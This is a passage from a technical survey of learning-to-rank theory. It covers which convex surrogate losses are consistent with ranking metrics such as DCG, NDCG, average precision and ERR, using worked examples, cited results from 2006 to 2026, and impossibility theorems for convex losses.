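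They tested this approach on 10,000 queries from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with about 100 results per query and 136 features per result. They used the Bradley–Terry model to generate between 200,000 and 1.6 million artificial comparisons from the relevance labels. They then trained one linear model with the pairwise logistic loss and another by regression on scores computed from groups of $k$ comparisons, and measured both by NDCG over 50 runs. The logistic loss did better for small $k$, but the regression did better for larger $k$, and its lead grew with the amount of data. Very large groups made the regression's results more variable, but it still beat the logistic loss.

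This experiment supports aggregation as a practical method, but it does not reproduce the failure in the four-comparison example. When scores are unrestricted, the logistic loss fits Bradley–Terry data exactly, so it would also have found the best order. As with MovieLens, the difference must come from the restriction to a linear model.

### Complete ratings

Pairwise methods performed well in practice, and in *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* (2012), Lan, Guo and colleagues argued that the negative result depends on an unusual kind of feedback. In most ranking datasets, people rate every item. The proof of the 2010 theorem uses a judgment in which 2 is preferred to 3 and 3 to 1, but 2 and 1 are not compared. Ratings cannot produce this judgment, because rating 2 above 3 and 3 above 1 also places 2 above 1.

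Lan and colleagues proved that pairwise losses are consistent for such data under a condition they call rank-differentiability. If item $i$ should rank above item $j$, every list of ratings that puts $i$ above $j$ must be at least as probable as the same list with the two ratings exchanged, and at least one must be more probable. The pairs for which this holds must form a ranking, possibly with ties. The penalty must be convex, non-negative, non-increasing and differentiable with a negative slope at zero, and the weight of a pair must not shrink as its ratings move further apart. Under these conditions, if the scores put $j$ above $i$, exchanging the two scores lowers the expected loss, so the minimizer cannot have that order.

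Two groups with opposite tastes will often violate the condition, as they do in the jaguar mixture. There, 40% of users give A, C and B the ratings 2, 1 and 0, and nobody gives the same ratings with B and C swapped. The condition therefore fails for B over C, although the majority prefers B and the logistic loss ranks the two pages correctly. Lan and his co-authors found that their condition is not stronger than the low-noise condition. The jaguar mixture shows that it is not weaker either, because the mixture has low noise when rating differences are used as weights.

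Complete ratings alone do not make pairwise losses consistent. Gao and Zhou had already proved this in 2011 for multilabel ranking, where each label is either relevant or irrelevant to an input and the relevant labels should come first. Suppose a photo is so blurred that people disagree about what it contains:

| Labels given | Share of people |
|---|---|
| outdoors, beach | 40% |
| outdoors | 20% |
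| kitchen | 35% |
| none | 5% |

The best order is outdoors, beach, kitchen, with an expected disagreement of 0.70. The pairwise logistic loss gives scores of 0 for outdoors, −0.96 for beach and −0.80 for kitchen, which puts kitchen above beach and raises the expected disagreement to 0.75. The loss fails for the same reason as before. A beach is always outdoors, so "beach" never wins a comparison with "outdoors", while "kitchen" wins 37% of its comparisons with "outdoors". The low-noise condition holds here with equality. The pairs differ in weight because "beach" and "outdoors" usually apply together, which gives no preference between them, and not because the pairs were sampled unevenly.

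### One loss per label

Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, proved that a simpler method is consistent for multilabel ranking: fit a separate logistic regression for each label and sort by the scores. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if label $i$ is relevant. The net preference between two labels is

$$P(Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0) - P(Y_i=0,\,Y_j=1) = P(Y_i=1) - P(Y_j=1),$$

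because adding the probability that both are relevant to each term on the left leaves the difference unchanged. The best order therefore depends only on how probable each label is, and not on which labels occur together. A pairwise loss does depend on this, since it gives separate weights to the two directions of each pair. For the blurred photo, the single-label scores are the log-odds 0.41, −0.41 and −0.62, which put "beach" above "kitchen".

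The proof replaces the true distribution with one in which the labels are independent but equally probable. This leaves the excess disagreement unchanged and turns the problem into bipartite ranking, with the labels as items. For $m$ labels and unit weights, the result is

$$\text{excess disagreement} \;\le\; m\sqrt{\frac m2\,\big(R_{\log}(f)-R_{\log}^*\big)},$$

where $R_{\log}$ is the sum of the single-label logistic risks. An excess risk of 0.005 with three labels allows at most 0.26 extra misordered pairs. If the target gives different people's judgments different weights, the same weights go into the regressions.

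Dembczyński and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 to 16,000 training examples. With independent labels, the single-label and pairwise logistic losses did about equally well. With dependent labels, the single-label loss had a small but steady advantage. They also compared the methods on five standard datasets, where the rank loss is the share of misordered pairs:

| Dataset | Labels | Pairwise logistic | Single-label logistic |
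|---|---|---|---|
| image | 5 | **0.2047** | 0.2065 |
| emotions | 6 | 0.1743 | **0.1657** |
| scene | 6 | 0.0861 | **0.0793** |
| yeast | 14 | **0.1728** | 0.1736 |
| mediamill | 101 | 0.0614 | **0.0472** |

With the exponential loss, the single-label method did better on four of the five. The results on artificial data fit the theory well, because the advantage appeared only when the labels depended on each other. The standard datasets are weaker evidence, since each result comes from one split of the data and nobody knows how strongly the labels depend on each other given the input.

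## Losses that recover the best NDCG ranking, 2006–2025

Fitting a separate regression to each label works in multilabel ranking because the best order depends on only one number per label. DCG and NDCG have the same property, although the number differs between them. A convex loss can therefore recover the best ranking for either metric if its targets are chosen for that metric.

### Regression on gains

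Write $G_i = 2^{y_i}-1$ for the gain of item $i$ and $c_k = 1/\log_2(1+k)$ for the discount at rank $k$. If item $i$ is at rank $k$ and item $j$ is further down at rank $l$, exchanging them changes the expected DCG by

$$(c_k - c_l)\,\big(\mathbb E[G_j] - \mathbb E[G_i]\big).$$

This is positive whenever $j$ has the higher expected gain, so the best ranking sorts the items by expected gain. Squared error is lowest at the mean, so a least-squares regression on the gains learns these expected values. The discounts do not appear in the sorting rule, so with unrestricted scores the regression needs no position weights like LambdaRank's.

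Cossock and Zhang (2006), in *Subset Ranking Using Regression*, related errors in the regression to losses in DCG. The longer version, *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, gives the bound for predicted gains $f_i$ and true expected gains $g_i$:

$$\text{excess DCG loss} \;\le\; \Big(2\sum_k c_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

To derive it, let $c(i)$ be the discount that item $i$ gets in the predicted ranking and $c^*(i)$ the discount it gets in the best one. The predicted ranking is the best possible for the gains $f$, so $\sum_i c(i) f_i \ge \sum_i c^*(i) f_i$. It follows that

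$$\sum_i \big(c^*(i) - c(i)\big)\,g_i \;\le\; \sum_i \big(c^*(i)-c(i)\big)(g_i - f_i),$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

If only the first ten results count, the first factor is 2.23. An excess regression risk of 0.005 then limits the excess DCG loss to 0.16. But the second factor adds up the errors on all items, which makes the bound weak for long lists. If the predictions for 1,000 pages are typically off by 0.1, the bound is 7.1, but DCG can't exceed 4.5 when gains are between 0 and 1.

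Cossock and Zhang therefore looked at which errors matter. Suppose the discounts are 2, 1 and 0, two pages have an expected gain of 1, and a third has 0. They show that the excess loss is at most the sum of the errors on the two good pages plus twice the error on the bad one, and that these weights are the smallest possible. The bad page's error counts double because overestimating that page can put it above both good pages, while underestimating one good page can drop only that page below the bad one. A second theorem extends this to long lists. The model must estimate the best pages accurately, but it only has to keep its predictions for the rest low enough that they stay away from the top.

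The training method follows this theorem. It uses a weighted squared error on the important pages and adds a penalty for the worst overestimate among pages known to be poor. Yahoo used a variant in its search engine but kept the weights secret.

### Why NDCG needs different targets

NDCG divides DCG by its best attainable value, $Z$, which depends on the labels and so varies from one judgment to the next. Suppose only page A is relevant for 45% of users, and only pages B and C are relevant for the other 55%. The best DCG is 1 for the first group and 1 + 0.631 = 1.631 for the second.

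| Page | Expected gain | Expected gain divided by best DCG |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55/1.631 = 0.337 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.337 |

The expected NDCG is

$$\sum_k c_k\, \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{G_{\sigma(k)}}{Z}\right],$$

which is the formula for expected DCG with $G_i/Z$ in place of $G_i$. The same exchange argument shows that the best ranking for NDCG sorts by the expected normalized gain, $v_i = \mathbb E[G_i/Z]$. That puts A first:

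| Ranking | Expected DCG | Expected NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.072 | **0.831** |
| B, A, C | 1.109 | 0.790 |
| B, C, A | **1.122** | 0.775 |

A regression on the gains converges to the ranking B, C, A, which loses 0.056 in NDCG. The gains have to be divided by $Z$ before they are averaged, because dividing every page's average gain by the same number would not change the ranking. In the "jaguar" mixture, dividing before or after averaging gave the same ranking, since both groups of users graded one page 2, one 1 and one 0, and $Z$ was therefore the same for everyone.

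Normalization also makes the best order of two pages depend on the rest of the list. If we add a page D that is relevant to the same users as A, the best DCG for those users rises to 1.631 and A's expected normalized gain falls to 0.276. B should now rank above A, even though the grades for both pages are unchanged. A model that scores each page from the query and that page alone cannot change their order when D is added. For DCG, such a model is enough if a randomly chosen editor grades all the pages for a query and each grade depends only on the query and the page, a condition that Cossock and Zhang consider natural for web search.

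### ListNet and ListMLE

Two popular listwise losses from 2007 and 2008 use probability models instead of regression. ListNet, from Cao and colleagues, uses the listwise cross-entropy $-\sum_i P^*_i \log P_i$ from the first section. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, $P_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the labels into target shares, $P_i^* = e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$.

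The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is $P_i - P_i^*$, so the expected loss is lowest when each share equals its average target. For users who want only A, the target shares are 0.576 for A and 0.212 each for B and C. For users who want B and C, they are 0.155 for A and 0.422 each for B and C. The averages are 0.345 for A and 0.328 each for B and C, so ListNet ranks A first, which is the best order for NDCG but not for DCG.

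ListMLE, from Xia and colleagues, treats the correct order as a series of choices. The model first picks one item from the whole list with the softmax probabilities, then one from the remaining items, and so on. For the order B, C, A, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_C}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product. If we order equally relevant pages at random, the minimizer scores A 0.47 below B and C. Each user who wants B and C contributes two choices against A, while each user who wants A contributes only one in its favor.

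We can compare the losses by varying the share of users who want only A. The table gives the share above which each method ranks A first.

| Loss or metric | Share |
|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy with target shares $y_i/\sum_j y_j$ | 0.333 |
| **Best order for NDCG** | **0.380** |
| ListNet | 0.423 |
| **Best order for DCG** | **0.500** |
| Squared error on gains, pairwise logistic loss | 0.500 |
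| ListMLE | 0.556 |

ListNet puts the pages in the wrong order for NDCG when the share is 0.40 and for DCG when it is 0.45. ListMLE puts them in the wrong order for NDCG at both shares. None of the losses in the table switches the order of the pages at 0.380, so all are inconsistent with NDCG.

### The condition for NDCG consistency

Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, characterized the surrogates that are consistent with NDCG and found that several common ones are not. Duchi and colleagues similarly state that a surrogate is consistent with NDCG if and only if scores that approach its lowest conditional risk eventually sort the items by expected normalized gain.

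The losses above can meet this condition without modification when $Z$ never varies. If every judgment marks exactly one item as relevant, for example, squared error, softmax cross-entropy and ListNet all give the best order. In general, the remedy is to change the targets. Two repaired losses are

$$\sum_i \Big(s_i - \frac{G_i}{Z}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_i \frac{G_i}{Z}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

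The first loss has its minimum at $s_i = v_i$. The second has its minimum where the softmax shares are proportional to $v_i$, which in the example are 0.40 for A and 0.30 each for B and C. The weights $G_i/Z$ in the second loss usually add up to more than one. Rescaling them to a probability distribution would undo the repair, because it replaces $Z$ with the total gain. With binary labels, the rescaled loss is the one in the first row of the table.

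Both repaired losses belong to a larger family built from Bregman divergences. For a convex function $F$, the Bregman divergence between vectors $a$ and $b$ is the amount by which $F(a)$ exceeds the tangent to $F$ at $b$:

$$D_F(a,b) = F(a) - F(b) - \nabla F(b)\cdot(a-b).$$

If $a$ is random with mean $\bar a$, then

$$\mathbb E\,D_F(a,b) = \mathbb E\,D_F(a,\bar a) + D_F(\bar a,b).$$

Let $a$ be the vector of normalized gains, with mean $\bar a$, and let $b$ be an order-preserving transformation of the scores. For a convex function $F$, the expected Bregman divergence is $\mathbb{E}[D_F(a, b)] = \mathbb{E}[D_F(a, \bar a)] + D_F(\bar a, b)$. The first term does not depend on $b$, so $b = \bar a$ minimizes the expected divergence. If $F$ is strictly convex, this minimizer is unique and sorts documents by their expected normalized gains $v_i$. Squared error is the case $F(a) = \lVert a\rVert^2$.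 *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) reports that Ravikumar and his co-authors also proved a converse, that under a slightly stronger notion of consistency every NDCG-consistent surrogate must be a Bregman divergence.

The excess surrogate risk is $D_F(\bar a, b)$, which for squared error is the total squared error in the estimates of $v_i$. Cossock and Zhang's inequality then applies to NDCG too, so an excess risk of 0.005 again limits the loss in NDCG over the first ten results to 0.16. Ravikumar and colleagues proved bounds of this kind, and better ones under a low-noise condition. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) later derived both results from a more general theory.

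The example shows why low noise helps. A and B have expected normalized gains of 0.450 and 0.337, a gap of 0.113. Estimates that reverse their order must have a total squared error of at least 0.113²/2 ≈ 0.0064, so the ranking is exactly right whenever the excess risk is below that value.

### Order-preserving losses

A pairwise loss can also meet the condition. Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, studied a class of losses that Zhang had proposed for classification with many classes. One member is

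$$\Phi(s,v) = \sum_i v_i \sum_{j\ne i} \phi(s_i - s_j).$$

The weight of a comparison depends only on the winning item. Two equally relevant items therefore contribute two opposing terms, whereas an ordinary pairwise loss omits such a pair. The loss is also linear in $v$, so its expected value depends only on each item's average weight.

A pair of items $i$ and $j$ has weight $v_i$ for ranking $i$ above $j$ and weight $v_j$ for the reverse. With the logistic penalty, the best score difference between them is $\log v_i - \log v_j$. The best differences for $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$ sum to the best difference for $(i, k)$, so scoring each item by $\log v_i$ minimizes the loss on all pairs at once. The same property made pairwise training consistent in bipartite ranking, but here it holds for any number of items and any distribution.

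In the blurred photo from the previous section, the labels "outdoors", "beach" and "kitchen" applied with probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, but the ordinary pairwise logistic loss ranked "kitchen" above "beach". With the label probabilities as average weights, the new loss gives them scores of 0, −0.41 and −0.54, which is the right order. Its extra terms count "beach" as a winner against "outdoors" whenever both labels apply.

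To use such a loss for a particular metric, we need a function that turns each judgment into one weight per item, such that sorting by the average weights is optimal. Buffoni and his co-authors call it a standardization function. For DCG it is the gain $G_i$, and for NDCG it is $G_i/Z$. They proved that an order-preserving loss can be consistent for a metric if and only if the metric has such a function. (The next section covers metrics that have none, and a theorem by Calauzènes and Usunier that some regression is consistent whenever any convex approach is.)

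In 2013 Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari derived excess risk bounds for several order-preserving losses and metrics like DCG. For the logistic penalty, a bound of this type takes three steps:

1. If the scores misorder items $i$ and $j$, the binary theory puts the excess risk on that pair at $(v_i-v_j)^2/\big(2(v_i+v_j)\big)$ or more.
2. We can turn the predicted ranking into the best one by exchanging neighbors that are in the wrong order. Each exchange raises the expected NDCG by at most $(c_1-c_2)\lvert v_i-v_j\rvert$, where $c_1-c_2 = 0.369$.
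3. Adding up over the misordered pairs with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for $m$ items,

$$\text{excess NDCG loss} \;\le\; 0.369\,\sqrt{2(m-1)\textstyle\sum_i v_i\;\big(\ell_\Phi(s) - \inf \ell_\Phi\big)}.$$

For pages A, B and C, an excess risk of 0.005 allows a loss of at most 0.055 in NDCG.

### Softmax cross-entropy as a bound on NDCG

Softmax cross-entropy with target shares $y_i/\sum_j y_j$ is a common choice for click data. In 2019 Bruch and colleagues proved that it bounds NDCG when labels are binary. The proof is short. The rank of item $i$ is one plus the number of items with higher scores, and each of those has $e^{s_j - s_i} > 1$. Hence

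$$r_i \;\le\; \sum_j e^{s_j-s_i} = \frac{1}{P_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r_i} \;\ge\; P_i.$$

With $n_+$ relevant items, the best DCG is at most $n_+$, so NDCG is at least the average of $P_i$ over the relevant items. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of $\log P_i$, which is minus the loss:

$$-\log \mathrm{NDCG} \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\log P_i.$$

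A low loss therefore guarantees a high NDCG, but the loss cannot be low when users disagree. In the example where 45% of users prefer A, the lowest expected loss is 1.07. At that value, the bound guarantees a geometric mean NDCG of only 0.34, which is below the 0.73 that the worst order of the three pages achieves. Minimizing the loss can also produce the wrong order. If 36% of users want only A, it ranks A first, with a share of 0.36 against 0.32 for B, although B has the higher expected normalized gain, 0.392.

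Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, proposed another cross-entropy loss. It is convex, bounds NDCG, and is consistent with NDCG in settings common in information retrieval. One such setting is data with one click per list, because normalization then has no effect.

### Squared approximations to softmax

A recommender system may have millions of items, and the softmax loss needs a sum of exponentials over all of them. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, replace the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around scores of zero. For $N$ items of which the user chose item $i$, this is

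$$\log N - s_i + \frac1N\sum_j s_j + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_j s_j^2 - \frac{1}{2N^2}\Big(\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The loss with all these terms is called RG×. Leaving out the last term gives a simpler loss, RG², which is equivalent to a squared error. For a user with $n$ chosen items, the target of this squared error is $N/n - 1$ for each chosen item and $-1$ for every other item.

The expansion is accurate only when the scores are near zero. With three items and scores of 1, 0 and 0, the softmax loss for the first item is 0.551 and the expansion gives 0.543. With scores of 5, 0 and 0, the softmax loss falls to 0.013, but the expansion still gives 0.543. This inaccuracy does not affect consistency, which depends only on the order of the scores at the minimum.

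Pu and colleagues prove that the excess DCG loss is at most a constant times the square root of the excess RG² risk. Their theorem does not cover NDCG, despite the paper's title. For example, when 45% of users favor page A over pages B and C, RG² scores B and C at 0.06 and A at −0.13, which is the best order for DCG but not for NDCG. They note that the distinction between DCG and NDCG disappears when each judgment contains a single click.

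The squared form makes training faster. In matrix factorization, each score is the product of a user vector and an item vector. With the item vectors fixed, the best user vectors have an exact formula, and vice versa, so the method alternates between the two. Pu and his co-authors tested this on three recommendation datasets, measuring NDCG over the first ten items:

| Loss | Training method | MovieLens | Electronics | Steam |
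|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (BPR) | gradient descent | 0.2116 | 0.0154 | 0.0521 |
| Softmax | gradient descent | 0.2849 | 0.0212 | 0.0579 |
| Older weighted squared error (WRMF) | alternating | 0.2797 | 0.0178 | 0.0544 |
| RG² | alternating | 0.2957 | 0.0229 | 0.0586 |
| RG× | alternating | **0.2975** | **0.0233** | **0.0590** |

RG× beat softmax by 6.0% on average over these datasets and two metrics, but did 3.3% worse on a fourth, which involved predicting links between wiki pages. RG× also converged faster than softmax in plots of validation scores against running time. The comparison with softmax changes both the loss and the training method, so it does not show which one caused the gain in accuracy. The comparison with WRMF is better evidence for the new targets, because both methods alternate between exact solutions.

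### What one metric guarantees about another

A model trained for one metric often has to serve another. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, bound the loss in NDCG by the loss in AUC, and the reverse, for lists with fixed binary labels. Both metrics depend on how far the relevant items have slipped from the top. AUC charges the same amount for each place lost, while NDCG charges $c_k - c_{k+1}$, which is 0.369 between ranks 1 and 2 but only 0.000015 between ranks 999 and 1,000. Taking the largest and smallest of these charges gives

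$$\text{NDCG loss} \le \frac{(c_1-c_2)\,n_+n_-}{\sum_{k\le n_+} c_k}\times \text{AUC loss}, \qquad \text{AUC loss} \le \frac{\sum_{k\le n_+} c_k}{(c_{n-1}-c_n)\,n_+n_-}\times\text{NDCG loss}.$$

For ten relevant items among 1,000, the factors are about 804 and 32. An NDCG within 0.01 of perfect therefore guarantees an AUC of at least 0.68. For an AUC within 0.01 of perfect, the first bound limits the NDCG loss only to about 8, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Counting pairs directly gives a better guarantee. At most 99 pairs are in the wrong order, so NDCG is at least about 0.55. With a fixed number of relevant items, the first factor grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the second grows only as the square of the logarithm of the length.

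The first bound is exact when the only relevant item is ranked second, but it can be very loose otherwise. If one irrelevant item is ranked above all ten relevant ones, the AUC loss is 0.001 and the bound on the NDCG loss is 0.81, while the actual NDCG loss is 0.16.

Pu and colleagues also state that the same rankings maximize AUC and NDCG when relevance is binary. Their proof assumes that the items are exchangeable, which pages A, B and C are not. When 45% of users want only A, the order B, C, A has the highest expected AUC, 0.55, but its NDCG is 0.056 below the best. So with noisy labels, a model can be optimal for AUC but not for NDCG.

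In their experiment on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, the pairwise logistic loss reached an AUC of 0.9212 and ListNet 0.9207. ListNet had the higher NDCG over the first ten films, 0.2434 to 0.2349. This pattern fits the metrics, since NDCG gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUC does, but the AUC difference is tiny and they report no margins of error.

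## Metrics that no convex loss can serve, 2012–2020

For DCG and NDCG, the best ranking sorts items by a single average for each item, and minimizing a convex loss can estimate that average. Pairwise disagreement, average precision (AP) and expected reciprocal rank (ERR) have no such number. Calauzènes and colleagues proved in 2012 that no convex function of the item scores is calibrated for any of these three targets. Their proof covers every convex loss on scores, pairwise or not, and unlike Duchi and colleagues' hardness argument, it makes no assumption about computing time.

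### Two best orders with nothing between them

Suppose 25% of judgments rank three items in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other 75% contain only a preference for item 3 over item 1.

| Order | Contradictions, full ranking (25%) | Contradictions, single preference (75%) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | **0.50** |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | **0.50** |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
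| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The net preferences form a cycle: 0.25 for item 1 over item 2, 0.25 for item 2 over item 3, and 0.50 for item 3 over item 1. There are two best orders, and each contradicts one of the two weaker preferences. Item 2 therefore belongs at the top or the bottom, not in the middle.

Scores of 0.23 for item 3, 0 for item 2 and −0.23 for item 1 minimize the pairwise logistic loss. The resulting order, 3, 2, 1, contradicts both weak preferences and has a disagreement of 0.75, while the lowest possible is 0.5. Sorting by net wins gives the same order.

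### Why convexity forces a tie

To see that every other convex loss fails too, suppose that some convex loss were calibrated for pairwise disagreement.

1. Move 1% of the probability to judgments that prefer item 2 to both other items. The order 2, 3, 1 now costs 0.495 and 3, 1, 2 costs 0.515, so 2, 3, 1 is the only best order. Calibration requires all near-optimal scores for this new distribution to have that order.
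2. Shrink the 1% toward zero. For each order, the lowest surrogate risk that scores in that order can reach changes continuously with the probabilities. Under the original distribution, scores in the order 2, 3, 1 therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk. Moving the probability to judgments that favor item 3 gives the same result for 3, 1, 2.
3. Take one near-optimal score vector of each kind and draw the straight line between them. The surrogate risk is an average of convex functions, so it is convex, and every point on the line is near-optimal as well.
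4. Item 2 scores above item 1 at one end of the line and below it at the other. Somewhere in between, the two items tie.
5. If item 3 is above the tie, breaking the tie at random gives 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1, with an average disagreement of 0.625. With item 3 anywhere else, the average is at least 0.75.

Some scores therefore have a surrogate risk arbitrarily close to the minimum but an excess disagreement of at least 0.125, which contradicts calibration.

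Calauzènes and his co-authors prove a general version for any metric where each item has some judgment under which only that item's rank matters. If one best order puts item A above item B and another puts B above A, there must be scores that tie A and B and produce only best orders, however ties are broken. DCG meets this condition because two such items have the same expected gain, so scoring every item by its expected gain ties them.

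### Average precision and ERR

The examples for AP and ERR use two items that are relevant together and a third that is relevant alone. For the "jaguar" query, car-seekers find the car maker's page B and the used-car dealer's page D relevant, and animal-seekers find only the encyclopaedia article A relevant. The table gives the expected value of each metric, where higher is better.

| Position of A | AP, if 5/13 (38.5%) want the animal | ERR, if 40% want the animal |
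|---|---|---|
| First | **0.744** | 0.400 |
| Middle | 0.705 | **0.450** |
| Last | **0.744** | 0.442 |

AP is highest when the two car pages, B and D, are adjacent, so A should come first or last. Some of the best orders put A above B and others put it below. But if A and B tie, breaking the tie at random sometimes puts A between B and D, whatever D's score, and this lowers AP. AP therefore fails the test.

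ERR rewards variety because the first car page has probably satisfied the user, so a second adds little. The best orders are B, A, D and D, A, B. B and D are the same on average, so a convex loss that treats all items alike has near-optimal scores in which they tie. With those scores, A ranks above both, below both or level with them, and the expected ERR is at most 0.442.

The theorem applies to many existing methods for these metrics. Calauzènes and his co-authors name SVMmap, a support vector machine for AP, and the convex losses that most entrants used in the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge, where ERR was the official metric. The theorem does not establish how often such methods go wrong on real queries.

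The impossibility result assumes that the loss is convex, that the model sorts the items by one score each, that the consistency guarantee must hold for every distribution, and that the loss takes one judgment at a time. If many judgments are available for the same query, a designer could compute the best order from their average and fit the scores to that order by least squares. This would be consistent, but for pairwise disagreement it requires solving an NP-hard ordering problem before training.

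### How many functions a convex method must learn

Convex methods can be consistent for all these targets when they use more than one score per item. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest $d$ for which some convex loss on $d$ numbers is calibrated, where any rule may turn those numbers into a prediction. The dimension is 1 for predicting a star rating under absolute error, and $N-1$ for predicting one of $N$ unrelated classes with a loss of 1 for every mistake.

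For ranking $n$ items, their bounds are:

| Target | Numbers needed | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | at most $n$ | at most 10 | at most 100 |
| Pairwise disagreement | $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-2$ to $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ | 43–45 | 4,948–4,950 |
| MAP (mean AP) | $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-4$ to $\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$ | 41–55 | 4,946–5,050 |

The upper bound for pairwise disagreement follows from its formula. Apart from a constant, a ranking's expected disagreement depends only on the net preference for each pair, so $n(n-1)/2$ numbers are enough to compare all rankings.

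The lower bound comes from counting equations. Suppose that every possible preference graph is equally likely, so that all rankings have the same expected error, and that a vector $u$ of $d$ numbers minimizes the surrogate risk. The average slope of the loss at $u$ is zero in each of the $d$ directions, which gives $d$ linear equations in the probabilities. If we change the probabilities slightly without violating these equations, $u$ remains the minimizer and the predicted ranking stays the same. Consistency requires this ranking to be optimal after the change and also after the opposite change. But if one change gives some other ranking a higher expected error than the predicted one, the opposite change gives it a lower expected error. The $d$ equations must therefore rule out every change that affects the differences in expected error between rankings. These differences can vary in about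 $n(n-1)/2$ independent directions, so $d$ must be about that large.

For lists of five or more items, this result is stronger than the 2012 theorem because it allows any prediction rule, not just sorting. For three items, the lower bound for pairwise disagreement is only 1, so the 2012 theorem is stronger.

### Regression on pairs

Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved that low-dimensional surrogates exist, but their construction was hard to use. In 2013, Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari, in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices*, gave a practical one based on least squares. Suppose the target loss splits into products of a number that depends only on the judgment $y$ and a number that depends only on the ranking $\sigma$:

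$$L(\sigma,y) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \alpha_k(y)\,\beta_k(\sigma).$$

If a loss has the form $\sum_{k=1}^d \alpha_k(y)\,\beta_k(\sigma)$, the expected loss of a ranking $\sigma$ depends on the distribution only through the $d$ averages $\mathbb E[\alpha_k(Y)]$. The method learns each average by least-squares regression and predicts the ranking with the smallest $\sum_k u_k\,\beta_k(\sigma)$, where $u_k$ is the output of regression $k$. The method is calibrated for every such loss.

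For pairwise disagreement, $\alpha$ is the weight $Y_{ij}$ of a preference and $\beta$ is 1 if the ranking contradicts it. In the three-item example, the regressions estimate the weights as 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and we can use these to calculate the pairwise disagreement of all six orders.

AP also splits into products. The precision at a relevant item's rank counts the relevant items down to that point, so each pair of relevant items contributes once, at the lower of the two positions:

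$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{y_i y_j}{n_+}\cdot\frac{1}{\max(r_i, r_j)}.$$

Because the sum includes $i=j$, the method must learn $u_{ij} = \mathbb E[y_iy_j/n_+]$ for every pair. This number measures how often two items are relevant together. In the AP example, it is 4/13 for B and D and zero for A with either car page, so the method can keep B and D together.

The difficulty now lies in the prediction step, as it did for two-stage methods that rank with a pair classifier. This step is again the feedback arc set problem for pairwise disagreement, and it is a quadratic assignment problem for AP. Ramaswamy and colleagues conjecture that the AP problem is NP-hard, as most quadratic assignment problems are.

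When $\alpha$ depends on only one item at a time, prediction is easy. The same theorem gives consistent regressions with one score per item for precision among the first $q$ results and for expected rank utility, a recommender-system measure in which an item's value shrinks by a constant factor with each place down the list.

### Distributions on which fast prediction still works

Fast prediction rules can also be consistent if the noise is restricted. For AP, Ramaswamy and colleagues sort the items by $u_{ii} = \mathbb E[y_i/n_+]$ alone, which needs only one regression per item. They prove that this is calibrated for distributions where, for all items $i$ and $j$,

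$$u_{ii} \ge u_{jj} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_{ii} \;\ge\; u_{jj} + \sum_{k \ne i,j} \max(u_{jk}-u_{ik},\,0).$$

Item $i$'s lead over item $j$ must outweigh any advantage that $j$ gains from being relevant together with other items. For pages A, B and D, this condition holds when fewer than a third or at least half of users want the animal. Sorting by $u_{ii}$ puts A first as soon as the share passes one third, while the best AP order does so only at 38.5%. Sorting by $u_{ii}$ is therefore wrong between these two values. It is right between 38.5% and 50% even though the condition fails there, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

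For pairwise disagreement, they keep the pair regressions and replace the hard prediction step with a simple one:

1. Draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $u_{ij} > u_{ji}$, with the difference as its weight.
2. If the arrows form a cycle, delete them one at a time, starting with the weakest, until no cycle is left.
3. Return any order that follows the remaining arrows.

The pair regressions are consistent whenever the true net preferences have no cycle, including cases where sorting by net wins fails. Duchi and colleagues' averaging method covers the same cases. The pair regressions can learn from one judgment per query, but they need $n(n-1)$ functions instead of $n$.

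In the three-item example, deleting the weakest arrow gives a best order despite the cycle, but this isn't guaranteed for longer lists.

### When one score per item is enough

The 2012 theorem left open whether some metrics have a consistent convex loss but no consistent regression. Calauzènes and Usunier settled this in 2020. They call a function $u$ of the judgment a utility function for a metric if sorting by the averages $\mathbb E[u_i(Y)]$ is optimal for every distribution, as it is with the standardization functions of the previous section.

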